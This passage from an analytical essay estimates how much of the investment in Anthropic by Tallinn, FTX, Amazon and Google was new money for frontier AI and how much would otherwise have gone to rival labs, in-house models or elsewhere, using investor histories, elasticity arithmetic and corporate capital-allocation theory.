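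Tallinn's claim concerns the investor-declines case, in which he alone stays out. Ellen meant a refusal by the whole community of people who worried about AI, which would have removed most of the known Series A investors. Tallinn accepted a version of this criticism. He granted that it is fair to object to his investment under functional decision theory, a proposed account of rational choice on which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Each of a dozen investors might correctly believe that the others would fill the gap if he declined, but the gap might go unfilled if all twelve declined.

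Tallinn's example of someone who had acted differently was Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose "b-money" proposal anticipated Bitcoin. Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He replied that decision theory had played no part in his choice, and guessed that people's choices are too loosely connected for the argument to apply to them. He had not wanted to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part personally in work that he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also expected that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

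None of these reasons for declining to invest depends on making Anthropic smaller. Someone who declines in order to keep an independent judgement succeeds even if another investor buys the shares, so Tallinn's argument about venture capital does not answer Wei Dai. Signalling is a partial exception, because a respected person's endorsement can attract staff and other investors. Tallinn said that this consideration had given him pause too, and that he had discussed it at the time with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

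Wei Dai's refusal is also rare evidence of what safety-minded investors do with money they don't put into Anthropic. When later asked whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times, given how much good the money could have done, he said he did not, partly because he struggled to find people or projects he could trust not to do more harm than good. He had often regretted funding others in the past. So the money he kept out of Anthropic probably did not go to a rival developer or pay for much safety research. He may be unusual, since Tallinn and Moskovitz had both found many organisations they were glad to fund.

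### Whether venture capital would have stepped in

Other startups that trained large general models were raising venture money at about the same time, which allows a rough test of Tallinn's claim.

| Company | Date | Amount raised | Investors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | September 2021 | $40 million | Index Ventures |
| Cohere | February 2022 | $125 million | Tiger Global |
| Adept | April 2022 | $65 million | Greylock, Addition |
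| Inflection | 2022 | $225 million | Greylock |
| Stability AI | October 2022 | $101 million | Coatue, Lightspeed |

Former Google researchers started Cohere, and one of Adept's founders had been a vice-president at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had led the work on GPT-3, a stronger record than most of these teams had. The rounds in the table therefore make it plausible that venture funds would have paid for a $124 million Series A, at least by early 2022. They are weaker evidence for May 2021, because none of them had closed by then. Venture funds could perhaps still have financed Anthropic's start that year. But the largest round in the table was well under half the size of Anthropic's $580 million Series B in April 2022, so the table gives no reason to think that venture funds would have paid for that too.

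The only detailed account of investors turning Anthropic down comes from Anjney Midha, who introduced the founders to venture capitalists and invested in the company himself. The venture firm a16z, where he was later a partner, writes that he was at the top of the founders' call list and that most of the industry then doubted that scaling laws would hold. Scaling laws are the regular improvements researchers had measured as they made models larger and trained them on more data. If those improvements did not continue, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a bigger model made little sense.

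According to the show notes for 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It* adds that most of them asked what GPT-3 was, and that the founders had hoped for $500 million before settling for $100 million. These details warrant caution because the summary wrongly places Bankman-Fried and Amazon in the first round. Bankman-Fried invested in the second round and Amazon in 2023.

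Midha also said, in an interview for Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, that some investors refused because they had already backed OpenAI. He recalled that it was "so hard for [Anthropic] to get going early on", and thought scarcity had made the company more efficient than labs that raise money easily.

This contradicts Tallinn on two points. The founders did seek venture money, at least through Midha, so a dislike of the profit motive cannot fully explain why the first round included so little of it. They also found it hard to raise. Each man has an interest in his own version, since Tallinn's reduces his responsibility for Anthropic and Midha's makes him one of the few who saw its promise. Midha's fund also put a few hundred million dollars into the company in 2026. Still, Midha's count of refusals is more specific than Tallinn's general belief that prominent founders can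 always find money.

A venture-funded Series A may still have been possible despite the 21 refusals, because a company needs only a few investors to accept. If one in 22 had accepted across 200 firms, about nine would have invested, and each would have had to contribute about $14 million to raise $124 million. But Midha presumably began with the firms most likely to agree, so the acceptance rate would probably have fallen as the search widened. A lower valuation might have persuaded some of those who refused, but not those who had never heard of GPT-3 or who felt bound to OpenAI.

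Prices suggest that venture investors' interest came later. A press report put Anthropic's Series B valuation at about $4 billion. Roughly a year afterwards, Clark, in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation*, reported that Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment at that valuation, not counting the new money. She linked the price to recent enthusiasm for generative AI. If both figures are right, FTX invested in April 2022 at about the same valuation as venture investors did after ChatGPT had made the field fashionable. Those investors would probably have offered less in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because FTX had since failed, leaving a large block of Anthropic shares to be sold, which may have held down the later price.

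### FTX and its customers' money

Bankman-Fried's $500 million bought non-voting shares in Anthropic, about an eighth of the company at a valuation of $4 billion. The investment became widely known in November 2022, when FTX ran out of money and a balance sheet that Bankman-Fried had shown to potential rescuers reached the press. The balance sheet listed the stake at $500 million.

Alameda had taken billions of dollars in money and cryptocurrency that FTX customers had deposited for trading. At Bankman-Fried's trial in New York, an accounting professor testifying for the prosecution traced customer deposits into venture investments, property and political donations. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. The following March, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and found that customers had lost $8 billion, FTX's shareholders $1.7 billion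 and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. Kaplan rejected the defence's argument that the bankruptcy would repay customers, comparing Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles stolen money in Las Vegas and wins.

Given the findings, what this investor would otherwise have done depends on what is assumed to have been different. If Bankman-Fried had left his customers' deposits alone, they would have kept their dollars and cryptocurrency, and hardly any of that would have reached an AI developer. If he had still taken the money but Anthropic had not existed, he would have spent it on something else.

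Sam Bankman-Fried's other investments are the best guide to where the $500 million he put into Anthropic would otherwise have gone. His companies put roughly $5 billion into several hundred firms and funds, most of them in cryptocurrency or finance. More than $1 billion went to Genesis Digital Assets, which mines bitcoin, $400 million to Modulo Capital, a new trading firm, and $200 million to funds run by Sequoia Capital. He also spent about $650 million on shares in the stockbroker Robinhood. Anthropic was by far his largest AI investment. If he had divided the $500 million among his other investments in the same proportions, almost none of it would have reached a frontier AI developer.

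That method may understate his interest in AI. Bankman-Fried belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of giving, and he took warnings about AI seriously. His main charity for such causes, the FTX Future Fund, announced in February 2022 that it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. Without Anthropic, he might have spent some of the $500 million on safety grants, which also lie outside frontier AI, or looked for another laboratory that claimed to care about safety. He made no comparable investment in such a rival, so assuming that a fifth of the money would have gone to one seems generous.

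If the same allowance holds for the other early investors, at most $141 million of the $704 million was diverted, and at least $563 million was new to frontier AI. These figures are judgements based on what the investors did with other money. The $563 million would be too high if, for example, OpenAI had been trying to raise money from the same people in 2021 and Anthropic had outbid it.

Anthropic received the $500 million in 2022 and could spend it from then on. FTX's bankruptcy did not reverse the payment. Under American law, the managers of a bankrupt company can sometimes recover money the company paid while insolvent if it got too little in return. If the shares had lost most of their value, the managers would have had a motive to argue that FTX had overpaid, and Anthropic might have had to return cash. But the shares rose, so it made more sense for the managers to sell them than to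 try to recover the payment.

The bankruptcy estate, the legal body that gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, sold the stake in 2024. Buyers paid about $884 million for roughly two-thirds of it in March and about $450 million for the rest in the following months. The largest buyer in March was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund. The $1.3 billion went through the estate to FTX's creditors, most of whom were customers. Anthropic received none of it because this was a secondary sale, in which an existing shareholder sells its shares.

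The sale may still have affected Anthropic's funding a little. Some buyers might have bought new shares from Anthropic if the estate had had none to sell, so the estate briefly competed with the company for investors. But the sale also brought in large institutions as shareholders, and they could invest again when Anthropic next needed money.

### How much one investor's dollar adds

Tallinn's claim and Midha's refusals both concern how readily other investors respond. Economists would treat this as a market in which the price of money is the return a company must offer, in practice the share of ownership it gives up for each dollar. If the price rises by 1 per cent, the company raises *d* per cent less and other investors offer *s* per cent more, where *d* and *s* are the elasticities of demand and supply.

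Let the company be raising an amount *Q*, nearly all of it from investors who respond to price. One more investor now adds a dollar regardless of price. The price changes by a small proportion *x* until the company again wants exactly what investors offer:

−*dxQ* = *sxQ* + 1, so *x* = −1/((*d* + *s*)*Q*).

The price of money falls, and the total raised rises by −*dxQ*, which equals *d*/(*d* + *s*). The rest of the dollar replaces money from other investors, who find the new price too low. The table keeps *d* at 1 and varies *s*. None of the values is an estimate for Anthropic.

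| *d* | *s* | Rise in the total raised | Money from others that drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 cents | 80 cents |
| 1 | 1 | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| 1 | 0.25 | 80 cents | 20 cents |
| 1 | 0 | $1 | Nothing |

The same arithmetic works in reverse. When *d* is 1 and *s* is 4, an investor who withholds a dollar makes the company only 20 cents poorer. The effect on frontier AI as a whole also depends on where everyone's spare money goes. Write *k* for *d*/(*d* + *s*), *o*ᵢ for the investor's own share of new money and *o*ⱼ for that of the investors who drop out. Anthropic gains *k*. Other developers gain (1 − *k*)(1 − *o*ⱼ) from the investors who dropped out and lose the 1 − *o*ᵢ that the first investor would have given them. The industry's total therefore changes by

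*k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *o*ⱼ) − (1 − *o*ᵢ) = *o*ᵢ − (1 − *k*)*o*ⱼ.

A hypothetical philanthropist invests a dollar in Anthropic, 90 cents of which would otherwise have gone outside frontier AI. The investment displaces venture funds that would have put half their money outside frontier AI. With *k* at 0.2, the industry's total rises by 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 50 cents. Anthropic gains 20 cents of that, and its rivals gain the other 30 because some of the displaced money goes to them. An early investor who was largely replaceable could therefore still have increased total funding for frontier AI.

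The formula suits an established company with many competing investors. Tremendous' *My $698,000 miss on Figure and Anthropic* (2026) describes a small investor who was investing $5,000 at a time around 2023 and passed on Anthropic at about a hundredth of its later $380 billion valuation. Anthropic raised $450 million from others in spring 2023, and his refusal is very unlikely to have reduced that amount.

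FTX was in a different position because it supplied 86 per cent of its round. The other investors' response applies only to the 14 per cent they were providing, which changes the formula to *d*/(*d* + 0.14*s*). With *d* at 1 and *s* at 4, an extra dollar from FTX adds about 64 cents instead of 20. Even that estimate is reliable only for small changes, and removing FTX's $500 million would have taken away most of the $580 million round. An elasticity also cannot measure the response of investors who were offering nothing, since any percentage of zero is zero. The refusals Midha describes suggest that a venture fund that stayed out in 2022 would probably not have invested at a lower price.

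A new company may also need a minimum amount before it can do anything useful. Suppose a laboratory needs $100 million of compute to train its first convincing model and has found $90 million. If the other $90 million comes in only once the last $10 million is found, each dollar of that $10 million adds ten dollars of funding, whereas the formula allows at most one. Early investors can also bring in later ones by vouching for the team. If the founders did cut their target from $500 million to $100 million, Anthropic was short of willing investors in 2021, and each dollar from Tallinn's group probably added most of a dollar to what it could spend.

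## Amazon: its own models, another laboratory, or neither

When Amazon offered Anthropic up to $4 billion in September 2023, Anthropic had raised little more than $1 billion from everyone else. Amazon was building its own language models, sold access to those of several smaller developers, and earned enough from retail and cloud computing to spend much more. The money could plausibly have gone to Amazon's own models, to another laboratory, or to something outside frontier AI, such as warehouses. The most likely alternative changed between 2023 and 2026.

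### The payments

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments, all through convertible notes, and got no board seat. Investor.bg's *Amazon ще инвестира още 4 млрд. долара в Anthropic*, which follows a CNBC report, lists $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, then Amazon's largest investment in an outside company. In November 2024 the two companies announced another $4 billion, and Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS) its main cloud provider for training models. The last of that money did not arrive until the final quarter of 2025, according to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

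In April 2026, Amazon made a much larger agreement, paying $5 billion at once and promising up to $20 billion more. Reuters' *Amazon to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic* (2026) described the $20 billion as subject to commercial milestones. That money becomes available as the agreed computing capacity arrives, and Anthropic then decides whether to draw it, according to the quarterly report. Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later share sales, and any amount it invested would be deducted from the $20 billion. It presumably used that option for its $5 billion in Series H.

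That accounts for the prospectus figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which show that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more. The commitment lapses in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Anthropic had so much cash before the listing that it may never ask for the rest. The judgements below therefore cover only the $18 billion that Amazon has paid.

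### Who else could have taken the money in 2023

OpenAI was the obvious rival to back, but in January 2023 it and Microsoft had extended their partnership and confirmed Microsoft's Azure as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI could in principle still have sold Amazon shares, but it could not have moved its training to Amazon's data centres and chips, as Amazon asked Anthropic to do. Ludlow, Day and Bass wrote in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) that many people saw AWS as a laggard because it had neither a hit product nor a prominent exclusive partner. A small stake in OpenAI would not have given AWS either of these.

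The other independent developers were much smaller. In the summer of 2023 Cohere raised $270 million, the Israeli company AI21 Labs $155 million, and Mistral, a French company only weeks old, about $113 million. Inflection's $1.3 billion round, which Microsoft and Nvidia joined, brings the total to about $1.8 billion. Amazon could have invested its first $1.25 billion in such companies, but it would have struggled to invest the full $8 billion it had promised Anthropic by the end of 2024. An investment in Inflection would also have gone badly, because Microsoft hired the company's founders and most of its staff in March 2024.

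Amazon could also sell a developer's models without owning part of the company. Its Bedrock service already offered cloud customers models from several companies, including Claude. A stake made sense mainly as a way to secure a large user for Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's one comparable investment that summer was a share of a $235 million round for Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download models. Without Anthropic, Amazon could have continued making small investments like this and reselling other companies' models.

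Ludlow and colleagues noted that AWS usually built its own products and made only modest acquisitions, which suggests that it would have turned to its own engineers. Amazon as a whole, though, had often bought stakes in partners it depended on, including cargo airlines and a maker of electric trucks. Those examples show that Amazon liked to invest in suppliers, but also that its strategic investments could easily have gone outside AI.

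### Titan, Olympus and Nova

Amazon announced Titan, its first family of large language models, in April 2023. In a talk in January 2024, James Hamilton, one of Amazon's most senior engineers, said that the company had trained a Titan model for 48 days on 13,760 Nvidia chips, at a cost of about $65 million. Amazon's first payment to Anthropic would have covered 19 such runs. The comparison leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but it suggests that Amazon's laboratory would have had difficulty spending an extra $4 billion at the scale it was working on in 2023.

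In November 2023, six weeks after the Anthropic announcement, the press reported that Amazon was already training a larger model, called Olympus, with two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. That was about twice as many as were then commonly reported for OpenAI's GPT-4. Rohit Prasad, previously the head scientist for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, led the work and reported directly to Andy Jassy, the chief executive. He drew researchers from Alexa and other parts of the company. Amazon never released a model under the Olympus name. In December 2024 it introduced a family of models called Nova, which it sold mainly on speed and low price.

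The first Anthropic investment did not stop Amazon from building its own models, but it may have made that work less urgent. In August 2024 the press reported that the new version of Alexa would rely mainly on Claude because Amazon's own software had performed poorly. Without Claude, Amazon would have had a stronger reason to spend on Olympus. Amazon does not publish the laboratory's budget or headcount, so outsiders cannot tell whether either changed when it invested in Anthropic.

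In June 2024 Amazon hired David Luan, the head of Adept, his co-founders and much of the staff, and paid for a licence to the company's technology. Press reports put the fee at about $330 million. Adept had raised some $415 million to build software that operates other software for a user, but by 2024 it could not easily afford to keep training large models. Two months later Amazon made a similar arrangement with Covariant, a robotics start-up whose co-founder Pieter Abbeel now leads Amazon's work on frontier models.

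The Adept fee was about a twelfth of the $4 billion that Amazon promised Anthropic that November. If the in-house laboratory mainly lacked researchers, it could hire whole teams for a few hundred million dollars, and several billion more would not have produced many more teams worth hiring. But if Anthropic had not existed, its researchers would have been working elsewhere. Some might have accepted an offer from Amazon, and its laboratory could then have used far more money.

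In June 2026, Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of Amazon's models and chips, admitted that its models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). He hoped to close the gap within a year. In July, Amazon began withdrawing most of its Nova models, including the largest, to concentrate on a single new one (Constantin 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*).

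That model, Ergo, came out on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and open weights, which anyone can download and modify. It scored 65.4 on Amazon's internal test of software engineering, behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (Shivam, *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). On another coding test, Amazon's published results put it ahead of both (PCQuest, *AWS re:Invent 2026*, 2026). Amazon ran both tests itself, and DeSantis conceded that Ergo fell short of the latest closed models overall. He also said at Amazon's conference that more models would follow (Khaleej Times, *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026). Amazon had therefore kept funding an expensive laboratory through three years of disappointing results, while it owned a large part of a company with better models.

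### OpenAI becomes available

Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in two stages. In January 2025 it kept only a right of first refusal on new capacity, and in October 2025 it gave that up too. Within days, OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with AWS. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it immediately. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion at AWS over eight years and to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

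Amazon may buy the remaining $35 billion in shares whenever it likes, and it must buy them if OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists on an American stock exchange, subject to further terms. The obligations end if the purchase has not happened by the end of 2028. Asked about his reasons, Jassy told CNBC that OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners", in an interview that Amazon quoted on its own site. An executive announcing a deal has reason to praise his new partner, but Amazon's $15 billion in cash is good evidence that he meant it.

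This removes the main objection to counting Amazon's later money in *r*, the share that would have reached a rival. By 2026 a large rival wanted capital, would use Amazon's chips and had already accepted Amazon as a shareholder. In 2023, people debating the question still had to guess whether Amazon would back such a rival.

Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 billion in Anthropic in the second, so investing in OpenAI did not stop it from investing in Anthropic. If the Anthropic money was diverted from OpenAI, Amazon would otherwise have given OpenAI more than $50 billion, or given it sooner. It might have done so, because without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had more customers and needed more computing, and Amazon would have had no other developer of that size training on Trainium. But $50 billion may have been as much as Amazon wanted to risk on one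 company.

Anthropic may even have helped OpenAI get the money. By the time of the OpenAI deal, Anthropic had spent more than two years training and running models on Amazon's chips, which gave OpenAI some reason to believe they worked. Amazon had also seen, from the rising value of its Anthropic stake, how profitable such investments could be. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) valued Amazon's first $8 billion in Anthropic at about $74 billion on paper by the spring of 2026. No one at Amazon has publicly said that either consideration influenced its investment in OpenAI, but if one did, part of that investment is induced spending and belongs in *I*.

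### How a large company divides its money

Whether Amazon's own models lost funding to Anthropic depends, as with Google and Gemini, on whether the budget was fixed. In what economists call an internal capital market, a company's headquarters collects cash from its divisions and decides which projects get it. Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) describes a headquarters that cannot raise enough for every good project, so it takes money from weaker projects to fund stronger ones, even when the weaker ones would have made a profit. An attractive new investment then reduces some other division's budget. Stein also argued that headquarters ranks projects best when they are in the same line of business. A stake in Anthropic and an in-house model are fairly easy to compare, so if Amazon had to cut something, the model was a natural candidate.

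In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), Owen Lamont found real companies behaving this way. The price of oil roughly halved in 1986, which cut oil companies' income without hurting the prospects of the unrelated businesses some of them owned. Those businesses still invested less than their competitors. A shortage of cash in one part of a company can evidently reduce spending in a different part.

A simple version of the theory gives an idea of the sums. Suppose Amazon funds each project up to the point where another dollar would earn only some minimum return. If money is plentiful, that minimum depends on what it costs Amazon to borrow, so cancelling the Anthropic investment leaves it unchanged and *h* is zero. If instead the company's total spending is fixed, the cancelled investment frees money, the minimum return falls a little, and every remaining project grows. Let *x*ⱼ be the size of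 project *j* and *e*ⱼ the percentage by which it grows when the minimum falls by 1 per cent. The in-house laboratory *m* then receives the share

*h* = *e*ₘ*x*ₘ / Σ *e*ⱼ*x*ⱼ.

Amazon's capital spending in 2023 was about $48 billion, which can represent everything else it might have built. The laboratory's $2 billion budget and the values of *e* are invented. The results assume that no outside rival is available.

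| How Amazon sets budgets | Share of each freed dollar that goes to its own models |
|---|---|
| It funds every project that looks profitable | Nothing |
| It has one fixed total, and all projects respond equally | 4 cents |
| It has one fixed total, and the laboratory responds five times as strongly | 17 cents |
| It has a separate fixed budget for frontier AI | $1 |

Even under a strict limit on Amazon's total spending, most of the money would therefore go to warehouses and ordinary data centres, because the laboratory was a small part of the company. *h* is large only if Amazon had a separate budget for frontier AI. Its spending in 2026 is evidence against such a budget. Amazon put $25 billion into the two developers in six months while its own laboratory prepared Ergo. In July it also raised its planned capital spending for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, according to *Amazon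 offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

The formula treats the projects as unrelated, which matters because Claude and Nova partly did the same job. If Anthropic had not existed, a good in-house model would have been worth more to Amazon, so Amazon might have given its own laboratory more money even with no shortage of cash. The Alexa episode suggests that this effect was real in 2024. It was probably weaker in 2026, when Amazon could have used OpenAI's models instead of Claude.

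Amazon had the cash in the early years. Its free cash flow, the money left from operations after paying for buildings and equipment, was about $21 billion in the twelve months to September 2023 and about $48 billion in the twelve months after that. But it was also cutting back. It laid off 27,000 office staff between late 2022 and the spring of 2023, and its capital spending fell by about $10 billion in 2023. Jassy was evidently making projects compete for money even though the company could have afforded to fund them.

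By 2026 Amazon's free cash flow had turned negative. Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. That outflow excludes what it spent on shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon covered part of the difference by borrowing, raising $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter alone, and ended that quarter with $143 billion in cash and securities. It could still pay for everything it wanted, but each investment now added to its debts. Its shares fell 7 per cent in after-hours trading when it published the September figures, partly because investors worried about how fast it was using up cash.

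Chips were scarcer than money. In October 2025 Amazon said that its Trainium2 chip was fully subscribed and that nearly 500,000 of them were in Project Rainier, a group of data centres built for Anthropic. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reported that managers told analysts they hoped other customers who wanted large groups of the chips would get a chance with the next version. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium chips. Over the preceding year Amazon had installed about 2.1 million AI chips of all kinds, a little over half of them Trainium.

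In the short run, Anthropic could hold back Amazon's own models even if they lost no funding, because a chip that is training Claude cannot train Nova at the same time. But Amazon might have ordered fewer chips without such a large customer, so its own laboratory would not have received a million of them. DeSantis also had to divide his time between the chips that Anthropic depended on and the models that competed with Claude, because he was responsible for both.

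### Judgements for 2023–2024 and for 2026

These estimates refer to the no-Anthropic case. The first row covers the $8 billion that Amazon promised in 2023 and 2024, some of which it paid in 2025. All the shares are judgements from the evidence above, and any of them could easily be wrong by 0.2.

| Money | Amount paid | *r*, rival developers | *h*, Amazon's own models | *o*, outside frontier AI | New money |
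|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised in 2023–2024 | $8 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $4.8 billion |
| Paid in 2026 | $10 billion | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.55 | $5.5 billion |

For the earlier money, *r* is low because OpenAI was tied to Microsoft and the other developers were too small. *h* is less certain. Amazon badly wanted a good model and had a laboratory trying to build one, so it would probably have spent more on the attempt if it could not use Claude. But that laboratory had trained a model for $65 million and was short of leading researchers, so it would have had trouble spending several billion dollars more. An internal memo showing that Amazon had turned down a request from the Olympus team in order to pay Anthropic would raise the estimate considerably, but none has become public.

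In 2026 the most likely alternative use within frontier AI was buying more OpenAI stock. Amazon's own models get a smaller share because the company was closing most of them down and could already use OpenAI's models in its products. More than half still falls outside frontier AI, mainly because Amazon was borrowing and could have borrowed less. On these figures, a little over $10 billion of the $18 billion would not otherwise have gone to frontier AI. If *o* were wrong by 0.2 in the same direction in both rows, that amount would be either $6.7 billion or $13.9 billion.

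The answer is different in the investor-declines case, especially for 2026. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that Amazon's April purchase valued the company at $350 billion, when other investors were offering to invest at valuations above $800 billion. At the higher price, Amazon's $5 billion of stock would have been worth over $11 billion. Anthropic accepted the lower price most likely because the same agreement secured up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. If Amazon had refused to invest but had still rented out the capacity, Anthropic could have raised the $5 billion from someone else and given up fewer shares. Replacing Amazon's investment would have been harder in 2023. Google agreed to invest $2 billion that October, so Amazon was not the only willing backer, but no one else is known to have offered $4 billion.

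## Google: money and chips that Gemini might have had

Google already owned a leading AI laboratory when it began investing in Anthropic. Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 from two of the company's research groups, builds the Gemini models, which compete with Claude. Amazon's weak laboratory would have struggled to use several billion dollars more, but Google could have given the money to DeepMind. Google therefore seems the investor most likely to have diverted money from its own AI research. Google also supplies Anthropic with Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs and uses to train Gemini, so Anthropic could have used chips meant for Gemini even if the investment didn't reduce Gemini's funding.

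### From $300 million to a $40 billion pledge

In February 2023 the press reported that Google had paid about $300 million for roughly a tenth of Anthropic. That October Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, with $500 million at once and the rest over time. *Google to supply AI chips to Anthropic in multibillion-dollar deal* (Alba, Ludlow and Metz, 2025) reports another $1 billion investment from early 2025 and a total of about $3 billion. Android Police's *Court documents show Google is heavily invested in AI startup Anthropic* mentions a $750 million convertible loan, due in September 2025 under terms agreed in 2023. The loan was probably an instalment of the original $2 billion, because Alba and colleagues still put the total at about $3 billion a month after it was due.

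Google then raised its investment about tenfold. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported on 24 April that Google would invest $10 billion immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) linked the investment to an expanded agreement under which Anthropic would get more computing capacity from Google and Broadcom, which helps design the TPUs.

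Five weeks later Google put several billion dollars of this pledge into Series H, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026) reported. Komo's figure of $10 billion is probably right, because it makes the published totals agree.

| Google's money | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in 2023–2025 | About $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Share purchase, April 2026 | $10 billion | $13 billion |
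| Series H, May 2026 | About $10 billion (inferred) | $23 billion |
| Private placement, November 2026 | $10 billion | $33 billion |
| Still available to Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | $43 billion |

The third running total matches the $23 billion in Anthropic's October prospectus. At that point $20 billion of the pledge remained, and the private placement used half of it. Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026) reported that Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion to the placement, on condition that the public sale went ahead. Anthropic may never draw the remaining $10 billion, so the judgements below cover only the $33 billion that Google paid or agreed to pay by November.

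### Why the published stakes differ

Published figures for Google's share of Anthropic range from 6.6 to 14 per cent. Court documents from early 2025 put it at 14 per cent. In October 2026 Bloomberg calculated "at least 6.6%" from the prospectus, and a month later an amended filing gave 13.7 per cent, although Google had not doubled its holding in between.

Most of the difference comes from what each figure counts. Bloomberg's was fully diluted, so it included shares Anthropic might have to issue later, for example to employees or lenders. Hindustan Times notes that Bloomberg's figure also left out Google's original $300 million purchase, which the prospectus did not describe. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* says the 13.7 per cent covers only shares that exist after the public sale and the placement. It also says each $1 change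 in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.8 billion to Google, so Google holds about 1.8 billion shares. At $83 a share, the $1.5 trillion valuation implies roughly 18 billion shares, including potential ones, which puts Google's stake nearer 10 per cent. The placement explains less than one percentage point of the remaining gap, and the early purchase may explain much of the rest.

Google therefore owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic's shares both before and after it invested another $30 billion. If the court documents and the later filing counted shares in roughly the same way, the new money mainly stopped other investors' purchases from shrinking Google's stake. Wanting to maintain that stake has little to do with how much Google wanted to spend on AI research.

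Google's stake in Anthropic gives it no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Its latest agreement limits the stake to 14.99 per cent, though Google can waive that limit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, explains that the non-voting shares become ordinary voting shares if Google sells them.

### What regulators established

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. It can review a deal only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another and the business is large enough in Britain. The CMA closed the Amazon case in September because Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies' combined share of supply did not reach 25 per cent. It closed the Google case in November after finding that Google's investment and cloud agreements had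 not given it material influence over Anthropic.

The second finding matters for the accounting because, if Google had controlled Anthropic, its investment might in effect have been in-house spending. But neither decision describes what Google or Amazon would have done without the partnership. The CMA considers that question when it judges whether a merger harms competition, but it closed both cases before that stage.

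In the United States, a case about internet search threatened Google's investment. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and in November the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search. Chatbots were starting to answer questions that people had previously typed into Google, and the department feared that Google could use its investments to weaken these competitors.

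Anthropic told the court in February 2025 that a forced sale would lower its market value and make it harder to raise capital, which would help better-funded rivals such as OpenAI. The department dropped the demand in March, saying that evidence from AI companies had shown a risk of unintended consequences. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

A forced sale would have been a secondary sale, so Anthropic would have kept the cash Google had already paid. Anthropic's argument was about its next funding round. At the Series E valuation of $61.5 billion, a 14 per cent stake was worth about $8.6 billion, or two and a half times what Anthropic raised in that round. Selling that much stock by a deadline could plausibly have pushed down the price of new shares.

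Investors nevertheless kept funding Anthropic while the proposal stood. Amazon promised another $4 billion in the week the department published the proposal, and Anthropic announced the $3.5 billion Series E a few days before the department withdrew it. These investors may have expected the proposal to fail. Still, their willingness to invest makes it hard to believe that Anthropic would have run out of money without Google in 2025. When Mehta declined to order the sale of Chrome in September 2025, he remarked on how much money was flowing into AI companies.

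### Was Gemini short of money?

No public document shows Google refusing DeepMind money in order to pay Anthropic. In the early years it had little reason to choose between them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $60 billion buying back its own shares in 2023, about 20 times everything it had invested in Anthropic by late 2025. A slightly smaller buyback would have covered any worthwhile research that DeepMind could not afford. After GPT-3 appeared, Google's leaders refused their own researchers' requests for more resources, according to Karen Hao's history, but they did so because they doubted the research, not because the company lacked money.

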